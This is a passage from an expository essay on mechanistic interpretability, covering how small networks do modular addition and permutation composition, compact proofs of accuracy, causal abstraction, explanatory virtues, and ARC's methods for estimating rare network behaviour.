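where n is the modulus. The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If the two numbers are opposite each other, that distance is zero. On the 12-hour clock, 10 + 4 is 2 and 9 + 3 is 0, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so this circle cannot tell them apart.

Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by cutting a network's embedding down to a single circle and checking which sums it still got right. In a Pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for certain differences between a and b. Keeping three circles raised overall accuracy to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. In a Clock network, accuracy did not depend on the difference, and three circles were enough for 100%. They also compared how a logit responds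 to small changes in each number's embedding. If only the midpoint matters, the two responses should be the same. Their similarity was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

Which procedure a network learned depended on its attention. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that ran from 0, where attention always mixes the two numbers equally, to 1, where it works normally. Networks learned the Pizza procedure at low settings and the Clock procedure at high ones. The change between them was sharp and came at a higher setting in wider networks. This makes sense because equal mixing can only average the inputs, whereas normal attention can multiply one input by something that depends on the other.

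These two explanations were incomplete. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or looping curves in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues had also established by trying every input that the Pizza's ReLU layer doubles the angle, but had not explained how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the layer's method as numerical integration. The units' outputs add up to roughly the right total, much as thin strips add up to the area under a curve.

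These results were a problem for universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks arrive at the same internal solution. The data were the same and the accuracy was perfect in both cases, but the networks seemed to use different procedures. Someone who wants explanations to describe mechanisms can accept a different explanation for each network. But if a small change of settings requires a new explanation even in a toy problem, there isn't much hope of explaining many networks from a few principles.

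### A common template

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about breaking a modulus into factors. Since 12 is 3 × 4, we can find 8 + 6 (mod 12) from two easier sums. Dividing 14 by 3 leaves 2, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing 14 by 4 also leaves 2, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10, and it must be 2 because that is the only number on both lists.

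Mathematicians call such lists cosets, and a wave can pick them out. At frequency 4 on the 12-hour clock, numbers that differ by 3 land on the same point of the circle, so a unit with this frequency responds equally to 2, 5, 8 and 11. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors, but the networks often learned just one frequency that matched a factor, along with several that did not. The moduli 59 and 113 are also prime, so they have no suitable factors.

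The researchers therefore use a looser version of a coset. An approximate coset is the set of numbers we reach by taking equal steps in both directions from the right answer, with the step size set by the frequency. At frequency 5 on the 12-hour clock the step is 5, so from 2 we reach 7 and 0 one way and 9 and 4 the other. These, with 2 itself, are the only five numbers with a positive score at f = 5 in the table. At f = 1 the step is 1, and the set is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two sets share only 0, 2 and 4, and 2 has the highest total score. The general method, which McCracken and colleagues call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, is to choose some frequencies, have units respond on an approximate coset for each, and add up the results.

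They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network chooses m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, as long as

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For n = 113, a probability of 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times larger needs only eight. The number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of n, and so does the largest number of factors n can have.

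To test this, McCracken and colleagues trained plain ReLU networks and both of Zhong's kinds of transformer, with one to four layers and many different moduli. The number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve in all three designs. The researchers also replaced each first-layer unit's input with the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b of the same frequency, and the networks kept their accuracy across a wide range of training settings. Later layers in the transformers also needed waves in a + b. The pattern may extend beyond these designs, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric rules in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

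It may seem strange that units which only add a wave in a to a wave in b can find a + b. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show how they do it, using a simplified network whose units square their input instead of applying ReLU. Write w for 2πf/n, and φ for the unit's phase, or how far its wave is shifted round the circle. Then

[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]² = 2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)]

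The last term is a wave in a + b, with a shift of 2φ. In the networks that He and colleagues trained, the weights leaving each unit had the same doubled shift, and the phases of different units were spread evenly round the circle. The unwanted terms therefore cancel when the network adds up the units, leaving a multiple of cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − k)). This is the Pizza's score with the first factor squared.

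If we add these scores over all frequencies, the highest peak is at a + b, but there are also peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 8 + 6 with a modulus of 23, the network should score 14 highest, with smaller peaks at 16 and 12. It is good for an explanation to make a prediction like this, which nobody would have guessed from the task.

### What the template rules out

The approximate theorem may be a deeper explanation or just a looser description. Part of it is certainly loose, because the definition of an approximate coset allows any number of steps from 1 to n, so a set can be small or include every number on the clock. Any single wave is also positive on one unbroken stretch of its circle, so a unit that computes a wave must respond on an approximate coset. Once we know that units compute waves, finding that they respond this way is no further evidence for the theory.

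The claim that networks use only a logarithmic number of frequencies is also less secure than it looks. The proof shows that this many are enough, but it doesn't rule out a network using more. One-layer ReLU networks without a learned embedding use every available frequency, about n/2 of them. McCracken and colleagues limit their claim to networks with a learned embedding or more than one hidden layer, and say they don't know why these behave differently.

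Still, the experiments could have refuted the theory. The number of frequencies in the deeper networks could have grown in proportion to n, or replacing the units with simple waves could have ruined the networks' accuracy. Neither happened over the range tested. These successes mostly support the claim that units compute waves and that a few waves are enough. The best evidence for a link with the remainder theorem is that networks with a modulus of 66 tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors, so in that case the theorem's name mainly makes the procedure sound familiar.

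The template covers more networks than the Clock and the Pizza do, but in less detail. In Kitcher's terms, it yields more conclusions from a less stringent pattern. It does not predict that, when cut down to one circle, a Pizza network will fail on opposite numbers and a Clock network will not. An engineer who wants to know which sums a damaged network will get wrong still needs the more specific explanations.

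Much the same team later made the riskier claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) prove that if first-layer units add simple waves with matching phases, the inputs to those units must form a filled disc, as the midpoints of pairs of points on a circle do. A Clock that had already added the angles would give only a ring. The team trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found that the phases closely matched in both kinds of transformer. They also downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found a disc.

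The proposal implies that the most familiar explanation is right about the network's outputs but wrong about how the network computes them, which seems too strong. In the transformers with normal attention, some first-layer units also carry a wave in a + b, so attention is doing a little of the multiplying that the Clock requires. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated Zhong's test of responses to the two embeddings, they described the two kinds of transformer as very close, but the two differed by 0.78 on a measure where the most dissimilar pair of designs scored 1.35. It would be more accurate to say that all these networks build on the same waves and that attention adds a varying amount of multiplication.

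Universality also depends on how closely we compare the networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared all the logits of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and found a correlation of just 0.45. Such networks can settle on different frequencies, which changes how they rank the wrong answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes ReLU networks whose weights are closer to square waves, which jump between two values, than to smooth ones. It also proves that idealised networks built from square waves can do the task perfectly if they are wide enough. For the ReLU networks, a smooth wave only approximates the weights, though it may still be a good account of how the network works.

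### Multiplication in the wrong order

Researchers studied multiplication with the same main tool they had used for addition, the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves. It had shown a handful of strong frequencies in the addition networks. For multiplication, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the network "employs all the frequencies equally". The network answered correctly but seemed to have no simple procedure.

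In June 2026, Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer on multiplication with the modulus 113, copying the set-up of Nanda and colleagues. Nguyen then put the numbers in a different order before taking the Fourier transform. The reordering uses the same idea as a slide rule, which multiplies by adding logarithms. With a modulus of 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except 0. So 2 is 3², 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 is 12, which leaves 5 when divided by 7. If we list the nonzero numbers by their exponents, multiplication becomes addition on a clock with one fewer number.

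In this order the same embedding looked simple, with only four frequencies standing out. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal a set of amounts is, from 0 if all are equal to nearly 1 if one makes up the whole total. For the strengths of the frequencies, it rose from 0.07 in the usual order to 0.58 in the new one. The number of ReLU units with more than 85% of their strength at a single frequency rose from none to 496 of 512.

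So the results looked disordered because researchers had listed the numbers in counting order. That order is so natural to people that it hardly seems like a choice, but it has no special role in multiplication. The Fourier transform and the earlier measurements were sound, but researchers mistook a complicated result from a familiar tool for a sign of a complicated network.

The opposite danger is that someone who tries enough orders may eventually find one that makes any network look tidy. Nguyen avoids this because the task determines the order. Using powers of a different number instead of 3 would only rename the frequencies and leave the Gini coefficient unchanged. Nguyen also found the same kind of simplicity for ten prime moduli, and in about 80% of training runs for 113. The new order shows that the network's activations contain simple waves, but Nguyen does not delete these waves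 to check that the network depends on them, which is the kind of intervention that supported the Clock.

This is a clear gain by the unification standard, since one argument now covers both addition and multiplication if we replace the numbers with exponents. The argument is harder to apply when the modulus is not prime. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the modulus 15, where 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both come to 12, so we can't work back from 12 and 3 to the first number. No single list of exponents can cover such a clock. The paper proposes that the network sorts numbers by the largest factor they share with the modulus and uses waves separately within each set. For the modulus 165 there are eight sets, and in the larger ones a minority of the frequencies accounted for over 94% of the embedding's strength. The explanation now needs a further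 step, in which the network finds the right set before it scores the answers. Most of the evidence comes from a single training run.

### Why training finds waves

All of this describes what trained networks do, but doesn't explain why gradient descent arrives at waves when a network could, in principle, add in other ways. Earlier work assumed from the start that waves were the right thing to look for, whereas Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training data.

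If the first number is x, the answer is always the second number moved x places round the clock. The training examples therefore amount to a collection of shifts, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under every shift. Wang and colleagues show that, when the starting weights are small, this makes each frequency in a unit grow almost independently of the others. Leaving out the phases, the equation is

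rate of change of u = C × v × w − λ × u

where u, v and w are the strengths of one frequency in the unit's weights for the first number, the second number and the output. C is a constant, and λ is the amount of weight decay. Similar equations hold for v and w. Because each strength grows with the product of the other two, a frequency with a small early lead pulls further and further ahead until it dominates the unit. He and colleagues found the same competition and compare it to a lottery, in which the random starting weights are the tickets. Weight decay sets the price of entry, since a unit shrinks away if none of its frequencies starts out strong enough.

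Wang and colleagues also trained networks with a tenth of the training answers replaced by random ones. With no weight decay, the network memorised all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and got every unseen sum wrong. With weight decay of λ = 0.0001, it still memorised the wrong answers but got nearly all the unseen sums right. At 0.0005 it memorised none of the wrong answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

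The theory describes early training from small weights, and is most exact when the network sees every possible sum. Nanda's network saw 30% of them and memorised them first, so the theory does not cover all of its training. After memorising, a network can keep learning while its training loss, the usual measure of progress, barely changes. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks with a modulus of 31 and followed them over a period in which the training loss varied by less than 8%. In every network, accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90% over that period.

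The main advantage of starting from the data is that it can show which patterns to look for before anyone trains a network. Wang and colleagues did this for XOR, an operation that compares two numbers digit by digit in binary, and found the frequencies they had predicted. The same reasoning should work for multiplication modulo a prime. Every nonzero number can be written as a power of one fixed number, and multiplying by x shifts the other number's exponent by the exponent of x. The data are again a collection of shifts, so the waves should appear when we list the numbers by exponent.

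## Networks that combine permutations: testing two rival explanations

On a clock, 8 + 6 and 6 + 8 give the same result, but order matters when we rearrange objects. Suppose five cards lie in a row, A B C D E. If we reverse the row and then swap the first two cards, we get D E C B A. If we swap the first two cards and then reverse the row, we get E D C A B. Mathematicians call a rearrangement a permutation. Five objects have 120 permutations, which together make up a group called S5.

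Several teams have trained small networks to take two of these permutations and output the permutation that has the same effect as applying both in turn. There are 14,400 possible pairs. As in the addition networks, each input arrives as a separate symbol. The network looks up a list of learned values for each permutation, passes both lists through one layer of ReLU units, and produces 120 logits. Two teams reached seemingly incompatible conclusions about how such networks do this.

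### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. We can write any permutation of five objects as a 5 × 5 matrix of 0s and 1s, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. A set of matrices that matches a group in this way is called a representation of the group. The 5 × 5 matrices can be reduced to 4 × 4 matrices, which form the standard representation. The sign representation assigns each permutation a single number, which is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

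The proposed procedure has three steps:

1. The first weights turn the two permutations, a and b, into matrices.
2. The ReLU units multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix for the combination, ab.
3. For each possible answer c, the final weights multiply this by the matrix that undoes c and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when c is the right answer, because undoing it puts every object back in its place.

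For the standard representation, the score is the number of cards that c and the right answer put in the same position, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 4, and no wrong answer scores more than 2, because two different rows of five cards can't match in exactly four positions. For addition on a clock, the matrices are rotations, and the procedure becomes the Clock. One explanation covers both addition and permutations, which is a gain by the unification standard.

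The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied used the sign and standard representations. The scores from these two accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and replacing the real logits with these scores cut the loss by 70%. The researchers also recovered the 4 × 4 matrices for ab from the activations almost exactly. When they deleted the part of the activations that carried these matrices, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

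Step 2 was the weak point. The matrix for ab accounted for only 11% of the variation in the units that handled the standard representation. The separate matrices for a and b accounted for most of the rest, leaving 12% unexplained. The researchers guessed that this 12% was a side effect of multiplying with ReLU, but did not show how the units multiply.

They also used the method to test universality. Networks trained on seven different groups all used the same three steps, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights often used different representations. They called this weak universality, as opposed to strong universality, in which every network would have the same features and circuits. They were puzzled that networks learned the standard representation of S5 more often than another representation made of 4 × 4 matrices, which performs better for a given total size of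 weights.

### Following one card

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this set-up and examined the numbers entering each unit. Most units received only a few different values, depending on which coset a permutation belonged to. One such coset contains the 24 permutations that move the card in position 5 to position 1.

Their example is a unit that helps to check whether the card in position 5 ends up in position 1. The permutation that acts first moves this card to some position k. The card ends up in position 1 only if the second permutation moves whatever is in position k to position 1. The unit adds one number for each permutation:

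| Position k | First permutation moves the card from 5 to k | Second permutation moves the card from k to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

Suppose the first permutation moves the card to position 2. If the second takes its card from position 2, the inputs are −2 and 2, which cancel, so the unit stays at zero. If the second takes its card from position 1, the sum is 2, and the unit's activity shows that the wrong card has ended up in position 1. But if the second takes its card from position 4, the sum is −4, which ReLU turns into zero, so the unit doesn't detect the mismatch. Another unit with all the signs reversed can detect it. Checking all 25 combinations of starting and finishing positions is enough to identify the answer.

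The researchers trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on permutations of six objects. More than 99% of the units showed the coset pattern to some degree, and most showed it almost perfectly. Deleting the units that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's inputs cut accuracy to zero, whereas reversing both left it at 100%, as we would expect if the inputs have to cancel. The researchers also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which is zero only when the inputs cancel exactly. Accuracy stayed at 100% and loss fell, which the matrix explanation does not predict.

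Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices, apart from the single number for the sign. They think the logits fit the matrix scores because the network counts how many cosets a candidate shares with the right answer. Logits can't show which explanation is right. In the card example, if each coset pairs a card with a position, the number of shared cosets is the number of cards in the same position, which is the matrix score plus 1.

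The matrix explanation covered more kinds of tasks, while the coset explanation gave more detail about individual units. Both teams could read every weight and test every input, and both supported their conclusions by intervening on the networks.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. They write a program that computes a minimum accuracy from the network's weights, and they prove that the true accuracy can never be lower. The program may use the explanation to reduce computation, but it has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

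The experiment used 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with nearly 17 million possible inputs. The transformers attend more to larger numbers, with attention growing about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1, and copy whatever they attend to.

| What the program does | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
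| Splits the network into separate paths and checks each one | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Uses the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

A program that always returns 0% would also be valid and would take no time, so Gross and colleagues judge an explanation by how close the guarantee comes to the true accuracy and how little computation it takes. They call the results compact proofs. In the last row, relying more heavily on the full explanation lowered the guarantee by 25 percentage points, which shows that the explanation was somewhat wrong about the networks, or at least incomplete.

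### Five points and their heights

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, applied this test to the permutation networks and found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The structure is easiest to picture with four objects, where each permutation corresponds to a way of turning or reflecting a tetrahedron so that its corners change places. With five objects, the corners become five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the standard matrices move these points onto one another.

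In the networks that fit the explanation, each unit corresponds to a pair of these points, p and q. Each point also has a height, measured along a direction that all the units share. The score of a candidate answer comes to

−(sum over all pairs) (p · Mq) × ReLU(height of p − height of q)

Here M is the matrix for undoing the first permutation, applying the candidate and then undoing the second. If the points are at distance 1 from the centre, p · Mq is 1 when M moves q onto p and −¼ otherwise. The score is therefore a constant minus 5/4 of the total distance that points move upwards. This distance is zero for the right candidate, because M then leaves every point where it is. A wrong candidate makes some points trade places, so if all the heights are different, at least one point moves up and the score is lower than for the right candidate.

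The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the card example are five such heights. Many other sets of numbers would also cancel for the right answer, but some of them would nearly cancel for wrong answers too. The coset explanation did not specify which sets the networks use. Wu and colleagues prove that a unit's input weights have the form they describe if and only if the weights come from a single representation and are constant on cosets. Each earlier team had therefore found a real property of the units, but neither had shown how the units work together.

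The new explanation also solves the puzzle about the two 4 × 4 representations. A circuit needs a unit for every pair of points. The standard representation needs five points and so 25 units, while the other needs at least 10 points and so at least 100 units. The network that Chughtai's team studied in detail had only 128 units.

To get a guarantee, Wu's program builds an ideal network that follows the formula exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer leads in the ideal network and how much the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and the differences could reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The lead in the ideal network is the same for every pair of permutations, so the program can find it with a single run.

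The team trained 100 networks on S5, and their true accuracy averaged 100%. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while Wu's program took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Its average guarantee was 50.4%, because most results were close to either 100% or zero. A program that used cosets guaranteed 0% every time, and the team could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

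A threefold reduction in work is small, and nobody needs a proof for a network with 14,400 inputs. But the reduction should be larger for larger groups, because the work of checking every input grows with the cube of the number of permutations, while the work of Wu's program grows only with the square.

The networks were right about essentially every input, so a guarantee of 0% is a failure of the explanation or of the program that uses it. Wu and colleagues accept that their coset program may have assumed worse than it needed to, since there is no fixed rule for turning an informal explanation into a program. But when they examined the networks for which their program failed, they found that many did depart from their explanation. In some, the units did not share a single direction for measuring height. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, so training may have settled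 on a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of points had no unit. Among the 55% of networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

The interventions had not revealed any of this. All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams had found. Wu's team also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not have been working as the coset explanation requires, and still got similar results. Reversing one input lowers accuracy and reversing both restores it, but several mechanisms would produce this pattern.

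Later work explains why training should produce units of roughly this kind. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend their analysis of addition to every finite group. They prove that when a network's units square their input and it sees every possible pair during training, each unit almost certainly ends up with a single representation. They also prove that the unit's weights reduce to the simplest kind of matrix, a column of numbers multiplied by a row. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives a similar result and describes it as essentially equivalent to Wu's main claim. That seems to overstate the similarity slightly, because such a matrix can use any point in space, whereas Wu's explanation needs a small set of points that the permutations move onto one another.

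### Larger networks

Nobody has yet produced a useful compact proof for a whole language model. Gross and colleagues had already seen the main obstacle. An explanation always leaves some of a network's activity unexplained, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts combine in the most harmful way, even if they mostly cancel in practice. If each layer could double the error it receives, ten layers could make an initial error about a thousand times larger.

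*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to turn any crosscoder into a proof, which removes the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. But for a small language model that writes children's stories, the guarantee for the whole network was empty, and only the guarantees for single layers had any content. Much of the error arose because several features acted on the same unit at once. Training the crosscoder to let one feature dominate each unit helped. When the researchers then kept only the dominant feature for each unit, a layer retained about 60% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

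*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) scales to pretrained transformers by proving the narrower claim that a mechanism observed on one input, such as part of the network attending to a particular word, persists for all sufficiently similar inputs. This could show that a finding is not a fluke of one example, but it does not guarantee that the network's answers are right.

### One network, thousands of explanations

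Most researchers therefore still rely on interventions, and many of their tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on the activations has the same effect as the matching intervention on the variables.

XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "not both", then outputs 1 if both are true. For the inputs 0 and 0, "A or B" is false, so the output is 0. Changing "A or B" to true would change the output to 1, because "not both" is already true. To test whether a hidden unit in a network represents "A or B", we can run the network on 1 and 0, copy the unit's activation, and insert it during a run on 0 and 0. The network passes this test if its output changes to 1. Its interchange-intervention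 accuracy is the share of such tests that it passes.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether tests like this single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three units so that the network was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's units could be read consistently as logic gates in 536 ways. They also started from algorithms, testing the one above and "A and not B, or B and not A". Together, the two algorithms fitted the network perfectly in 159 ways.

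As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and their activations. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. Perhaps we don't need a unique explanation, as long as the one we have lets us predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. We could also prefer the simplest explanation, but in these experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation, and it would be odd to reject a completely different algorithm because it needs one more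 unit. Other options are to require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it would otherwise leave out, or to pass several kinds of test.

The numbers are large partly because the tests were weak. A circuit that can compute XOR alone may not be what computes it when the other units are present. XOR also has only four input combinations, so many arrangements of gates can match it. When the team trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Compact proofs are stricter in both respects, because they have to bound the effect of every weight on every input. But two different explanations could still lead to equally good proofs.

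### When the map does the work

Matching activations to variables can cause a deeper problem. Information in a network often spreads over many units, so researchers usually transform the activations before looking for variables in them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if this transformation can be arbitrarily complicated. The most important assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations then still contain all the information in the input, so a sufficiently complicated transformation can compute from them whatever the algorithm would have computed. An explanation of this kind would fit any behaviour, as would Kitcher's example of a theory that fate decrees everything.

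They showed this with language models that had to complete sentences such as "After Ana and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the answer is Ana. With complicated maps, untrained models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. These models therefore seemed to implement an algorithm that solves the task, even though they could not do the task.

The usual defence is to allow only linear maps, which take weighted sums of activations. This avoids the problem but assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes don't. Their own results suggest another defence. As training went on, simpler maps were enough to get a perfect score. If a trained network needs only a simple map and a random one needs a complicated map, the difference is evidence about what the trained network has learned. We should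 then treat the map as part of the explanation and penalise the explanation for the map's complexity. But Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled rule for trading accuracy against complexity.

### A list of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose their Explanatory Virtues Framework for disputes like these, and open with the one about permutations. They require an explanation to be causal and testable, among other things, and then judge it by virtues that they think make it more likely to be true. The three they consider most important are simplicity, success with new data, and being hard to vary, which means that small changes would make the explanation worse.

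Unification is also on the list. For two observations, their formula is

unification of E = average of log [ P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E)) ]

The same ratio appears in their measure of how well an explanation ties together the observations we already have. Unification is its average over everything we might observe, weighted by how likely E makes each outcome.

Suppose an explanation gives each of two networks a 50% chance of learning the standard representation, and an 80% chance that the two will agree. The probability that both learn it is 0.4, as is the probability that neither does, and each of the two ways of disagreeing has a probability of 0.1. If the networks agree, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6, and its logarithm in base 2 is 0.68. If they disagree, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4, with a logarithm of −1.32. The average is

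0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × (−1.32) ≈ 0.28 bits

An explanation scores 0 if it treats the two networks as independent. It also scores 0 if it makes every outcome certain, as with the ten-number network. Scores are higher for explanations that imply the observations go together but leave each of them uncertain. Friedman and Kitcher counted laws or patterns of argument instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that conspiracy theories tend to be unusually good at tying facts together, and rely on simplicity to rule them out.

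They use the framework to grade four methods: clustering of inputs or activations, sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into a few features at a time), circuit analysis and compact proofs. All four get the lowest mark for unification. Circuit researchers, for example, mostly study one circuit at a time and give no particular credit when the explanations of two tasks share parts. Compact proofs do best overall, though Jaburi helped to develop them for the permutation networks. The marks are judgements against a written rubric, not results calculated from the formulas.

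The list of virtues was hardly needed to choose between explanations of the permutation networks. Wu's explanation gave better guarantees than the coset explanation, ran faster than checking every input, and accounted for what both earlier teams had seen. Choosing is harder when virtues conflict, as strong guarantees and low computation do for the networks that pick the largest number. One program guaranteed 95.3% accuracy, while another guaranteed 70.2% with a sixteenth of the computation.

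Ayonrinde and Jaburi do weigh accuracy against complexity in their definition of being hard to vary. They score an explanation by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy, and it counts as hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. But the matrix and coset explanations are not small edits of each other, so both could meet the definition. In general, the framework lets researchers weigh the virtues according to what they want the explanation for. This is reasonable for an engineer choosing a tool, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the virtues are signs of truth, because how a network works does not depend on what anyone wants to do with it.

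## Small networks and a chess engine: must people be able to grasp an explanation?

A computer can check a compact proof without anybody reading it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, doesn't expect people to read its explanations. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation is written in a formal language and may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm takes this explanation as input and estimates how the network behaves.

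ARC's main concern is with rare disasters. We can estimate how often a network will do something catastrophic by running it on random inputs and counting the catastrophic outputs, but if the chance is one in a billion, a million runs will probably produce none. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and we know enough about the network to see that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but ARC reckons that about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

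### Competing with random sampling

Understanding the ten-number network can save computation. Suppose its inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and we want to know how often it answers "far". If the true share is p and we try N random inputs, the expected squared error of our estimate is p(1 − p)/N. With 10,000 inputs we would typically be wrong by about 0.2 percentage points, and reducing that to 0.01 points would take more than four million. But we know that the network answers "far" when its input is more than 2 away from zero, so we can find the share, 4.55%, in a table of the bell curve.

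ARC judges explanations in this way, by how much error remains after a given amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, with which an algorithm can do at least as well as random sampling. If sampling uses 1/ε² runs, the algorithm has to meet these limits:

time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × (time for one run)

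squared error ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

Without a further requirement, an explanation could pass by stating only the network's average output. ARC therefore requires the same explanation to help answer randomly chosen questions about the network, and measures the average error across them.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which means roughly that it works from the network's structure and never assumes that untried inputs behave like the ones it has tried. Say a network has 1,024 possible inputs, a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, and the first 100 inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic algorithm would give 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it has found nothing that connects the other 924 inputs with the first 100, so it still estimates 0 for them. If the output really is always 1, there should be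 a reason, and the explanation should supply it. ARC is this strict because a network might behave well on every input that anyone tries and badly on others. But a researcher at ARC admits that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

So far the approach has worked best on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied plain layered networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

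The method relies on the activations staying close enough to a bell curve that a few corrections suffice. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular complicated departures from that curve important. The algorithm would then need advice about which ones to track, and that advice would be the explanation. AIcrowd, which ran a contest with ARC in 2026 to improve the estimates for random networks, calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

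### Counting surprises

Estimating well doesn't require a complete explanation, so ARC has a separate measure for that. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* asks how surprising a behaviour still is once we have the explanation, and adds any surprises in the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains

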